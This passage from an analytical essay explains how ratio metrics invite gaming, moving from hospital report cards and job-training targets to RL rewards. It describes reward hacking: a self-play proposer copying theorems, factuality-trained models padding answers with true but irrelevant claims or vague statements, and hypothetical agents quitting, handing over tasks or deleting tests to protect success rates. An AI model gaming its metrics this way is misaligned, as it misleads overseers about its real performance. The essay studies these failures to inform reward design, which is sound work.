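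The study compared bypass patients with heart attack patients. Surgeons have a lot of choice over who gets a bypass because the operation is usually planned. Heart attack patients arrive as emergencies and generally stay where they arrive, so hospitals have almost no choice over whom they treat. If bypass patients become healthier on average before surgery and heart attack patients don't become healthier on arrival, selection is the likely cause.

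The study measured how sick patients were by hospital spending on them in the year before admission. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending fell from an average of $4,850 to $4,511 for bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, and stayed at about $3,660 elsewhere. For heart attack patients, it rose by 8.5% in the two states and 9.4% elsewhere. With controls for hospital characteristics, the severity of bypass patients' illness in the two states fell by about 4% to 5% relative to other states.

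Refusing sick patients seems to have been only part of this. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. The whole increase came from patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Among sicker patients the rate barely changed in the main analysis, though it fell by about one percentage point when Dranove and colleagues used only three neighbouring states for comparison. So hospitals improved their mix largely by adding easy cases to the denominator. Sicker patients did get fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way of opening arteries, and all patients waited longer for treatment.

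Sicker patients' rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points relative to healthier patients, and their rate of second heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not rise significantly in the other. Healthier patients had slightly less heart failure, and hospital spending rose for both groups. Dranove and colleagues conclude that publication left patients worse off, at least in the short run.

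The heart failure result is larger than the fall in angioplasty, which was 1.5 to 1.7 points for sicker patients, so missed angioplasties can't explain all of it. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and other changes in practice, which they could not observe, also harmed patients. With only the neighbouring states for comparison, the estimate drops to about 1.6 points but remains statistically significant.

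They then repeated the analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done, and found that the death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point. Anyone who looked only at the published rate would have thought the policy was working.

### Studies that found an improvement

Peterson, DeLong and colleagues had reached a much more favourable conclusion in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (1998). Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients, compared with 19% nationally. The share of New Yorkers who went to another state for the operation fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and older heart attack patients became more likely to have a bypass.

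These access results are evidence that New York's surgeons did not simply stop operating on difficult patients. But Dranove and colleagues also found more operations in total, and average access can rise even if the extra operations go to healthier people. The two studies conflict on one point, since Peterson and colleagues report that New York's surgical patients were becoming riskier. The Peterson data stop in 1992, before publication of surgeons' individual results could have had much effect.

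Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, compared New York hospitals from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state first flagged a hospital for high mortality, the hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, a tenth of the average hospital's volume. The loss came from low-risk patients, and the number of high-risk patients did not change. Adjusted mortality at flagged hospitals fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8% before the flag.

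This is good evidence that flagged hospitals did not respond by taking fewer of the hardest cases. But it can't rule out a statewide change, because the method compares flagged hospitals with others in the same year. Some of the improvement may also be regression to the mean, since a hospital that was flagged partly because of bad luck will usually do better later. Cutler and colleagues cite a study which found that between 1990 and 1992 mortality fell about as much in Massachusetts, which had no such programme, as in New York.

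Later reviews are mildly favourable to publishing results. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) reports that pooled studies suggest it mostly helps and may reduce deaths, but the findings vary a lot. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) finds modest improvements in some outcomes along with avoidance of high-risk cases. Avoidance is a particularly serious worry for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly can't pump enough blood. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support in Patients with Cardiogenic Shock* cites evidence that these patients are less likely to have their arteries opened in states that publish results. Publication may well have both improved care at the worst hospitals and made doctors more cautious about the sickest patients.

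### Risk adjustment

New York tries to remove the incentive to avoid sick patients by adjusting for risk. A statistical model predicts each patient's chance of dying from recorded conditions such as diabetes, kidney failure or an earlier heart attack. Cutler and colleagues calculate a hospital's adjusted rate as

observed deaths / predicted deaths × the statewide death rate.

Suppose a state has two equally skilled hospitals with 1,000 patients each. The model predicts a 1% risk of death for routine patients and 10% for severe ones, and it is right on average. Of the 2,000 patients, 74 die, so the statewide death rate is 3.7%.

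| | Routine patients | Severe patients | Observed deaths | Predicted deaths | Raw rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 900 | 100 | 19 | 19 | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Hospital B | 500 | 500 | 55 | 55 | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Hospital B after selecting | 500 | 250 | 17.5 | 30 | 2.3% | 2.2% |

Hospital B's raw rate is almost three times as high as A's, but their adjusted rates are equal. B also can't improve its adjusted rate by turning away severe patients at random, because each one it turns away lowers both the top and the bottom of the fraction by 0.1 deaths.

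In the last row, B's surgeons use information that the model leaves out. When they examine the severe patients, they can tell that half are frail, with a true risk of 15%, and half are robust, with a true risk of 5%. The model assigns all of them a risk of 10%. If B turns away the 250 frail patients, its adjusted rate falls from 3.7% to 2.2%, although its surgeons are no better than before. If a quarter of those patients die without the operation, 25 more die than if B had operated. A hospital that accepted them all would record 37.5 deaths among them, compared with the model's prediction of 25.

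Risk adjustment replaces the number of patients in the denominator with the number of predicted deaths, but a version of the marginal rule still applies. A hospital improves its score by refusing any patient whose ratio of true to predicted risk is higher than the hospital's current ratio of observed to predicted deaths. A more detailed model would narrow the gap between true and predicted risk, but a surgeon who has met the patient will usually know something the model leaves out. Dranove and colleagues point out that a database may record that a patient has diabetes but miss how complicated the case is.

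The risk model can also be wrong on average for a whole class of patients. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* warns that if a model underpredicts risk in the hardest cases, doctors who take those cases will look incompetent. It mentions that EuroSCORE II, a model for heart surgery, was poorly calibrated for emergency operations.

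Even perfect risk adjustment leaves surgeons some incentive to avoid sick patients, because sick patients' results vary more. Dranove and colleagues argue that a surgeon may lose more from a run of bad luck that puts her at the bottom of the rankings than she would gain from equally good luck. The incentive is stronger when a published rate is based on few operations, as many are.

They suggest reporting deaths among everyone with an illness, such as heart attack patients, so that a hospital can't improve its rate by choosing whom to operate on. California and Wisconsin reported by illness, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust shift in surgery there and a small fall in heart failure. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because those reports used less detailed data and may have had little influence on doctors. A rate for all heart attack patients is also a weaker measure of surgeons'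 performance, since most of these patients never have a bypass.

### Job training

The Job Training Partnership Act, a US law of 1982, funded more than 600 local centres that trained people on low incomes. States rewarded centres for their trainees' employment rates and wages, measured when trainees left the programme or about three months later. These rewards could add as much as 20% to 30% to a successful centre's regular budget.

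Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, define cream skimming as enrolling people who help a training centre meet its short-run targets instead of those who should gain most from the training in the long run. They cite an estimate from Tennessee that 70.7% of trainees found jobs, but only 61.6% would have if eligible people had taken part at random. Caseworkers did not cause all of this difference, since many of the least educated people had never heard of the programme.

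Caseworkers didn't always follow the incentive. At the centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, they favoured applicants with low expected earnings, apparently to help those most in need. The reward went into the centre's budget rather than staff pay, which may have made it easier to ignore.

Heckman and colleagues tested whether cream skimming wasted money, using an experiment at 16 centres that randomly gave or refused training to accepted applicants. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without training, so they had to assume that it did not change how people ranked by earnings. On that assumption, the gain was fairly even across most of the earnings range, although women in the bottom fifth gained nothing over 18 months. Choosing applicants with better prospects therefore made little difference to the total benefit, and Heckman and colleagues conclude that the objection to it has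 to be about fairness. Koning and Heinrich (2013) similarly found that job-placement providers on performance contracts selected their clients, with little effect on overall results.

Heckman and colleagues divided trainees into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and employment, and compared each group's short-run results with its long-run gains from training. The correlation was close to zero, and in many cases negative. So a centre could have a high employment rate without having helped its trainees much, just as a surgeon can have a high survival rate by operating on people who would have lived anyway.

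Some states tried to steer enrolment by paying more for particular groups. Courty, Kim and Marschke found in *Curbing Creamskimming* that caseworkers then enrolled more people from those groups, and that the additional recruits performed worse than the others. This suggests that caseworkers had been taking each group's strongest candidates first. The payments reduced selection between groups, but caseworkers could still select within each group, as they can under risk adjustment.

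### Choosing when to count

Centres could also change their employment rates without changing whom they enrolled. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) studied the rule that let a centre record a trainee's job status on any day up to 90 days after training ended. The best strategy was to record trainees with jobs immediately, and to wait to record the others until they found work or the 90 days ran out.

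Centres did roughly that. Courty and Marschke report that the delay raised the measured employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%. Their chapter appears in a 2011 book edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, also called *The Performance of Performance Standards*.

The end of the year offered another opportunity. Suppose a centre needs a 60% employment rate to win an award, has already counted 100 people, and is holding back 20 who are unemployed:

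- If 75 of the 100 have jobs, it can count all 20 and still have 62.5%, so it clears them from its books.
- If 66 have jobs, it counts 10 of the 20, which brings the rate to exactly 60%, and saves the rest for next year.
- If 55 have jobs, it can't win this year. It counts all 20 now so that they won't hurt its chances next year.

Courty and Marschke found this pattern in the records. A centre's employment rate could therefore look worse than its work justified in a bad year and better than it justified in the next.

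They think this did real harm beyond distorting the figures. Training raised earnings less at centres that manipulated their timing more. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained in June gained less. This is probably because managing the figures took staff time away from training, although centres that were already worse might also have had more need to manipulate them.

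### Programs that write their own tasks

Some methods for training language models let a program choose the tasks. In self-play, a proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and an automatic checker marks the answers. One model can be both proposer and solver. The solver earns reward for correct answers, and the designer has to decide what to reward the proposer for.

Rewarding the proposer for solved tasks would be a mistake. If its reward is s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, it does best by proposing tasks the solver always gets right, such as adding one and one. The success rate would then be perfect, but a solver trained with GRPO would learn nothing, because all its attempts would get the same score.

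Rewarding the proposer when the solver fails has the opposite problem, because an impossible task maximises the reward. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes asymmetric self-play, a method from robotics that uses this reward. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) warns that proposers trained only to make tasks difficult often write ill-posed or unsolvable ones, so it rewards only tasks that pass a quality check. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) gives the proposer no reward for a task whose completion the program can't verify.

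*Absolute Zero* (2025) trains one model to both propose and solve tasks, without any outside data, and aims to reward proposing tasks from which the solver can learn. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives this reward as 1 − s when s, the solver's success rate on the task, is strictly between 0 and 1. A task that the solver always or never solves earns no such reward.

On paper this favours the hardest task that the solver manages at least once. But s comes from a limited number of attempts, and *Explorer-Zero*, for example, uses eight. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward over eight attempts is

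(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸,

where the second term is the chance that all eight fail and the proposer gets nothing. The table compares this with the two simpler rules.

| Chance of solving the task (p) | Reward for success | Reward for failure | *Absolute Zero*'s rule, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
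| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With more attempts per task, the proposer would do best with harder tasks.

It is less clear how much this reward improves training. *CompassPlay* tested it on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. After self-play on coding tasks, average coding accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 55.0% when the model was trained only on the solver's objective. On mathematics, the figures were 47.7% and 48.0%. The solver-only results come from a single run, so differences this small may be due to chance.

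The solver can also learn more from one task than from another with the same success rate. *CompassPlay* therefore rewards the proposer for tasks that would change the solver's parameters in a similar direction as a set of reference solutions would. This raised accuracy to 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics.

In a second experiment, on proving theorems, the proposer learned to exploit the new reward by copying. Its prompt contained a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference solution was that theorem's proof. The easiest way to match the reference was to copy the theorem, often with the names changed. By round 75, 96% of the eligible tasks were near-copies. Under the difficulty reward, the share had dropped below 1% by round 40. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the new theorem differed from the original suppressed the copying.

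### Programs that decline, quit or hand over tasks

These self-play experiments provide little evidence about an agent scored on its own success rate, because they don't test whether it would pick easier tasks, quit early or escalate to a person. The arithmetic suggests that it would if training gave it the chance, just as it might leave individual questions blank or delete tests that its program fails.

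Suppose a customer-service agent resolves 90% of the requests it keeps and can pass the rest to a human. Each request it resolves saves the human 20 minutes, and each failed attempt wastes 5 minutes of the customer's time. The agent should attempt any request it has more than a 20% chance of resolving, because at 20% the expected time saved (0.2 × 20 minutes) equals the expected time lost (0.8 × 5 minutes). But to protect its success rate, it would hand over every request it has less than a 90% chance of resolving.

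Quitting may be an even easier way to raise the rate, because an agent usually knows more halfway through a task than at the start. Suppose it would succeed at 60 of 100 tasks, and abandoned tasks don't count. If it foresees 36 of the 40 failures and abandons those tasks, its success rate is 60 out of 64, or 94%. Like the training centres with their 90 days, the agent has improved its record by choosing when to count.

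The designer can prevent this by dividing by every task assigned, including those the agent dropped or handed over, much as Dranove and colleagues propose reporting on all heart attack patients. The rate is then 60% whether or not the agent quits. But a handover counts the same as a failure, so the agent has no reason to hand over a task it probably can't do, even when a person could finish it in a minute.

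## Reward per step

An agent is sometimes right to abandon a task halfway, because it can spend the time it saves on something better. Dividing reward by time accounts for this. But an agent that can stop early or start over also controls the denominator, so a high reward per step may mean only that it did very little.

### Average reward

Average reward is the reward an agent earns per time step over the long run. It suits continuing tasks, which have no natural end. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives routing internet packets, managing warehouse stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre as examples. Total reward is little help in comparing policies for such tasks because it can grow without limit under both good and mediocre policies.

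If a policy earns an expected total of R(T) in its first T steps, its average reward is

ρ = the limit of R(T)/T as T grows.

The usual alternative, discounting, keeps the total finite by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. This can change which policy looks best. In an example from Naik and colleagues, an agent chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 after five steps. Suppose both choices take five steps, with the 1 arriving on the first step and the 2 on the last. Always taking the 2 earns 0.4 per step, compared with 0.2 for always taking the 1. But an agent that discounts will take the 1 if γ is below about 0.84, because 2 × 0.84⁴ is about 1.

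If γ is close enough to 1, maximising discounted reward leads to the same policy as maximising average reward. But how close it has to be depends on the task, and Naik and colleagues point out that most algorithms for learning discounted values become unstable as γ approaches 1. They recommend maximising average reward directly.

### What a step costs

An average describes a whole policy, but the agent also needs a way to judge single states and actions. For this it uses the differential value of a state, which Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, call the bias:

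V(s) = the expected sum of (reward − ρ) over all steps from s onwards.

Each step carries a charge of ρ, the policy's own average reward. A positive value means that the agent will collect more from s onwards than its average rate would bring in. An action improves on the policy's usual behaviour in a state if

reward − ρ + V(next state) > V(current state).

An action that earns nothing immediately can therefore still be worthwhile, provided it leads to a state good enough to cover the charge.

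For the best policy, the amount subtracted from the reward at each step is the r of the fractional programming theorem, with total reward as N and the number of steps as D. Uribe Muriel and colleagues make the connection by following the agent between two visits to the same state. Its average reward per step equals the expected reward between the visits divided by the expected number of steps. If r is subtracted at every step, the best policy's expected total between visits is zero, which is the theorem's maximum.

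So a detour is worth taking only if it adds more reward per extra step than the agent's average. As the agent improves during training, that average rises, and a detour that was worth taking early may not be worth taking later. This is sensible as long as the agent can earn its average with the time it saves.

Actions often take different amounts of time. To account for this, Uribe Muriel and colleagues subtract ρk from the reward for an action of length k, and the average becomes expected reward divided by expected total length. The same formula works if k measures energy or money.

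In one of their test problems, an agent can be selective without shrinking the denominator. Ten servers share a queue. At each step the agent accepts or rejects the customer at the front, who pays 8 with probability 0.4, or 4, 2 or 1 with probability 0.2 each. A busy server becomes free with probability 0.06 per step. Even with all ten busy, only 0.6 servers become free per step on average, so the agent has to turn many customers away. The best policy earns about 3.28 per step and never rejects a customer who pays 8 if a server is free.

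Accepting and rejecting a customer each take one step, so the 3.28 subtracted per step cancels out when the two choices are compared. A customer who pays only 1 may therefore be worth accepting when most servers are idle. Rejecting that customer makes sense when servers are scarce, because it keeps a server free for someone who will probably pay more.

### When unused time is worth nothing

Suppose task A gives a reward of 1 and takes 2 steps, while task B gives a reward of 10 and takes 40 steps. The reward per step is 0.5 for task A and 0.25 for task B.

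If the agent can always repeat A, it should do only A. In the 40 steps that B takes, it could do A 20 times and earn 20 instead of 10. Subtracting 0.5 per step gives the same answer, since this takes 20 from B's reward of 10.

If each task comes up only once and the agent has no other use for its time, it should do both. But the agent gets a higher reward per step by stopping after A:

| Plan | Reward | Steps worked | Reward per step worked | Reward per step of a 100-step day |
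|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| B only | 10 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| A, then B | 11 | 42 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

An agent that maximises reward per step worked skips B and so gives up a reward of 10 to save 40 steps that would earn nothing elsewhere. It still values each step at 0.5, although it can no longer earn that much anywhere. If the objective instead subtracted a fixed amount c from the total reward for each step, with c set to what a step could earn in its best other use, the agent would do B whenever c was below 0.25. Here c is zero, so the agent would do B.

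The last column shows another fix, which is to count idle steps. The agent can't shorten the day, so dividing by 100 leaves the ranking by total reward unchanged. This works if the designer knows how long the day is, but it fails over an endless horizon, because any finite total reward averages out to zero and all three plans tie. Hisaki and Ono (2024), in *RVI-SAC*, describe this problem for robots that fall over. Once the run has ended, the robot earns zero forever, so its average reward is zero however well it walked.

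### Falling over to start again

Researchers avoid this by returning the fallen robot to the start and letting it continue to earn reward. The task then never ends, but the agent can choose to fall to return to the start.

A simulated walker might earn 1 per step for the first 50 steps after a restart and 0.5 per step after that, perhaps because it starts at the top of a slope. If restarts are free and instant, the walker learns to fall over every 50 steps, because this earns a long-run average of 1 per step, while walking on earns about 0.5.

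Now suppose each restart costs C. A walker that falls after T steps, where T is at least 50, collects 50 + 0.5(T − 50) − C. Dividing by T gives an average reward of

0.5 + (25 − C)/T.

If C is below 25, the second term is positive and shrinks as T grows, so the walker does best by falling at step 50. Falling earlier doesn't help, because the average is then 1 − C/T, which rises with T. If C is above 25, the second term is negative and the walker should never fall. The threshold is 25 because a restart gives the walker 50 steps with 0.5 more reward per step than it would get by walking on.

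The right value of C depends on how much damage a fall does, so it isn't always above 25. If a fall does damage worth 10, a walker that falls every 50 steps earns 0.8 a step after the damage is subtracted, which is still more than the slower walker's 0.5. Setting C to 100 would then produce the slower walker for no good reason. If a fall wrecks an expensive robot, even 100 may be far too low.

In practice, agents do accept more restarts in exchange for higher reward. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) compared agents trained on separate episodes with agents trained on a continuing version of the same tasks. In the continuing robot tasks, each restart carried a penalty of 10. When both groups ran on the continuing version, the agents trained on it collected more reward by choosing actions that brought higher reward but led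 to more restarts. Wan and colleagues see this as a benefit, because a robot that avoids falling no matter what may miss better rewards.

Raising the penalty reduced the number of restarts, as expected, but in some cases it also increased the total reward. This is a little surprising, because a heavier penalty on one option would never increase a perfect optimiser's total reward. The penalty therefore seems to help agents learn, as well as representing how bad a fall is.

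Restarts can also help learning. When Wan and colleagues removed them, agents did much worse on several tasks. A simulated humanoid that was supposed to stand up spent long periods stuck in a low position that earned little reward. Occasional random restarts got it out of such positions. If a designer penalizes restarts heavily, the agent may learn to avoid them too early and lose some of this benefit.

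### Setting the restart cost

The simplest option is a fixed penalty. Zhang and Ross use one in ATRPO, their average-reward version of TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. When a robot falls during training, it loses 100 points and continues from a random starting state. The penalty does not apply in testing, where a run ends at the first fall or at a time limit and is scored by its total reward.

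On Humanoid, the hardest of the three simulated robots used to test ATRPO, ATRPO scored 50.1% more than TRPO with the best discount factor when runs could last up to 1,000 steps, and 913% more when they could last up to 10,000. The second figure probably reflects how long the robots stayed upright more than how fast they moved. The ATRPO robot completed all 10,000 steps with all ten random seeds, while the TRPO robot's median run lasted about 450 steps. On HalfCheetah, a robot whose runs do not end when it falls, TRPO did just as well as ATRPO with a suitable discount factor.

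The penalty for falling can't explain ATRPO's advantage by itself, because Zhang and Ross also trained TRPO with the same penalty, and TRPO performed about as well with it as without it. Changing the size of ATRPO's penalty made little difference, except on Humanoid, where penalties of 200 and 500 hurt its performance but it still beat TRPO.

Hisaki and Ono found that the size of the penalty mattered much more. Their algorithm, RVI-SAC, is an average-reward version of soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the agent for varying its actions. They tried fixed penalties of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on Ant, a four-legged robot. A penalty of 10 worked best, and the others lowered performance, including the 100 that ATRPO uses.

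They therefore let the designer choose how often the robot may fall and leave the algorithm to find the cost. In their experiments, the limit was one fall per 1,000 steps. The agent maximises

average reward − λ × (falls per step − 0.001),

where λ is the restart cost. The algorithm estimates how often the current policy falls, then raises λ if the robot falls too often and lowers it if the robot falls less often than the limit allows.

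RVI-SAC matched or beat SAC with its best discount factor on five of six robot tasks, all except HalfCheetah. When Hisaki and Ono gave SAC the same automatic restart penalty, RVI-SAC still did better on all four tasks in which a robot can fall. This suggests, as with ATRPO, that the average-reward objective itself contributed to the improvement.

Setting the penalty automatically still requires a judgement about falls. In the walker example, falling every 50 steps is twenty times as often as the limit allows, so λ rises. When λ reaches 25, the walker earns the same whether it falls or walks on, and it can meet the limit by falling once every 1,000 steps, which earns 0.525 per step before the penalty. λ should therefore settle near 25 whether a fall does damage worth 10 or 10,000. The designer now has to guess the right number of falls instead of the right penalty, which may be easier and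 doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, set the penalty for a restart to the agent's recent average reward per step, so that it scales with the rewards. In the walker example the penalty would be about 1, far too small to stop the walker from falling. But on the standard robot tasks their algorithm outperformed ATRPO and two other average-reward methods. A small penalty may be enough in those tasks because a restart brings no bonus like the walker's slope, and the robot has to get moving again. Adamczyk and colleagues say that even defining an optimal restart penalty is an open question.

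Hisaki and Ono score the trained robot mainly by its total reward over 1,000 steps, but they also report total reward divided by the number of steps it survived. By the second measure, a walker that falls at step 50 and stays down scores 1, while one that completes all 1,000 steps scores 0.525, even though it collects 525 points instead of 50. RVI-SAC did well overall on both measures, so this does not undermine their results. Reward per step survived would be a bad training target, though, because a robot could improve its score by falling as soon as its rewards began to drop.

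### Dividing by the length of an answer

When a language model writes an answer, each token is one step, so GRPO's division by the answer's length looks like another reward per step.

Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by an answer's length weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. For instance, a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 receives a penalty of 0.0029 per token if it is 200 tokens long, but only 0.00029 per token if it is 2,000 tokens long.

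Liu and colleagues derive the policy gradient and conclude that it should not include this division by length. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. To increase expected reward, the update multiplies the gradient of that whole sum by the advantage, without dividing by the number of tokens.

Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). PPO is an older algorithm, and its published formula doesn't include the division. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where programmers pack text into blocks of a fixed length. Dividing by that length is harmless because the model can't change it, but in reinforcement learning the length depends on what the model writes.

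Even so, GRPO's division by response length changes the update and not the reward, so it is not a ratio objective. Two models with the same accuracy get the same average reward even if one writes ten times as much. A true ratio objective, such as correct answers per thousand tokens, would favour shorter wrong answers, because extra tokens increase the denominator without adding to the numerator. GRPO's divisor favours longer wrong answers, because padding raises any ratio with a negative numerator.

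The two problems therefore need different remedies. Replacing the length with a constant, as Liu and colleagues do in Dr. GRPO, corrects the update without changing the designer's objective. It doesn't reward brevity, so a designer who wants short answers has to penalize tokens in the reward.

The flaw also affects how researchers interpret training. The answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, grew steadily longer during training, and people often took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that the divisor may have caused part of this growth. They gave a small Llama model extra pretraining on mathematics and then trained it with each method. With GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, which could easily look like the model learning to think for longer. Dr. GRPO curbed the increase in length.

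Other experiments are consistent with this account but do not measure how much of the growth the divisor causes. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that another fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used right answers alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used Liu and colleagues' corrected loss to repeat its comparison of training on right answers and training on wrong answers, and performance followed the same trends. The divisor may therefore affect the length of answers more than their accuracy.

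*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* adds that answers tend to get shorter when the model is often right and longer when it is often wrong. The effect is larger in GSPO, perhaps because GSPO applies its limit on large updates to whole answers instead of single tokens. This excludes a much larger share of tokens from the update, which may upset the rough balance between right and wrong answers.

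Recent training recipes use different divisors. GSPO divides by each answer's own length, while DAPO and Dr. GRPO do not. Researchers were still proposing new corrections in 2026, including a length-unbiased version of GSPO and the separate averages of Huang and colleagues. It isn't clear that any of them has become standard. Readers also can't infer a training run's divisor from the name of its algorithm, since the code in all five PPO codebases differed from the published formula.

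## Factual precision as a reward for long answers

A biography can contain thirty true statements and ten false ones, so marking the whole answer right or wrong doesn't show how much of it is true. Researchers usually score long answers on factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports. The claims the model includes determine both the numerator and the denominator.

### Counting claims

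Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, describe a tool of the same name that measures precision in three steps:

1. A language model reads the answer one sentence at a time, using nearby sentences as context, and lists the verifiable claims. It skips advice, opinions and fiction.
2. A program searches Google for each claim and collects up to ten results.
3. A language model labels the claim "supported" if the results back up every part of it, and "unsupported" otherwise.

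If F of the T claims are supported, the answer's precision is F/T.

An unsupported claim may still be true. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, which supported 55%, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive on the rest. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two people checked another 300 claims. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Training on this score therefore rewards well-documented facts more than obscure ones, even when both are true.

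The score also depends on how the tool splits the text into claims. SAFE, an earlier tool, split a statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". VeriScore's instructions are meant to avoid this. *Core* (2024) describes two tricks that raise precision under such tools: making vague, trivially true statements, and repeating or paraphrasing the facts most likely to be right.

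### One safe fact or fifty

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) points out that an answer with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty correct facts and no mistakes, but is much easier for a model to produce. By the marginal rule, adding any doubtful claim to one certain fact lowers the answer's expected precision.

Short answers are also more likely to get a perfect score by chance. Suppose each claim has a 70% chance of being supported, independently of the others. Expected precision is then 70% at any length, but the chance of a perfect score is 34% for an answer with three claims and about 1 in 44,000 for an answer with thirty. Someone who samples ten answers of varying lengths and keeps the most precise one will therefore tend to keep a short one.

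Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case when they compared an untrained model with five versions trained to be more factual. The version with the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, wrote about one sentence per person. It averaged 0.4 supported claims per biography, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. It had been trained on short questions, without precision as the target, and it kept giving short answers when asked for biographies.

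On more general questions, the same version usually made no claims at all, which leaves precision as 0/0. Amatya and colleagues scored these empty answers as zero, giving the version an overall precision of 10.1%, by far the lowest of the six. Leaving them out would have raised it to 78.1%, probably the highest.

### Training on precision

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested precision as a training reward on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They first sampled ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions and fine-tuned the model on the most precise one. They then trained it on about 4,000 more questions with the Dr. GRPO version of GRPO. This second stage is online, meaning that the model learns from answers it writes during training. An answer in the wrong format scored −1, and any other answer scored

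F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW.

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail with diminishing returns, so going from 5 supported claims to 10 adds about four times as much as going from 30 to 35. In the third, W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two terms count.

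Checking an answer with the original VeriScore took about two minutes, which is too slow when training needs thousands of scores. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran many of the steps in parallel and cut this to under five seconds.

The table gives averages over six sets of test questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. (Precision is averaged over separate answers, so it can't be recovered from the average claim counts.)

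| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the most precise samples | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Then online, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
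| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

As the arithmetic predicts, the fine-tuned model's precision rose by 11 points while its number of supported claims fell by a quarter. This drop may have occurred partly because the most precise of ten samples is often short.

Online training on precision alone raised supported claims from the original model's 23.5 to 30.0 and cut unsupported claims from 22.1 to 10.1, but the judge preferred the original model's answers more than half the time. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues think some of the new facts had little to do with the question. When they added the detail term, precision and detail both rose further, but the trained model's win rate against the original fell to 36.9%. They looked at the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant.

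In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

Adding the preference term to precision raised the win rate to 54.4%, but lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one. The paper recommends this version as its main model. The win rate slightly favors it, because the preference term rewards the model during training for beating the original model's answers, and the win rate measures nearly the same thing with GPT-4o as judge. The reward could still be gamed with the term included. With the larger weight on detail, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original but again lost most comparisons.

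Controlling length didn't solve the problem either. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned model to prefer the more precise of two of its own answers, using only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%. The resulting model reached 67.8% precision with 25.7 supported claims, but its win rate was 37.8%.

### Why the answers did not shrink

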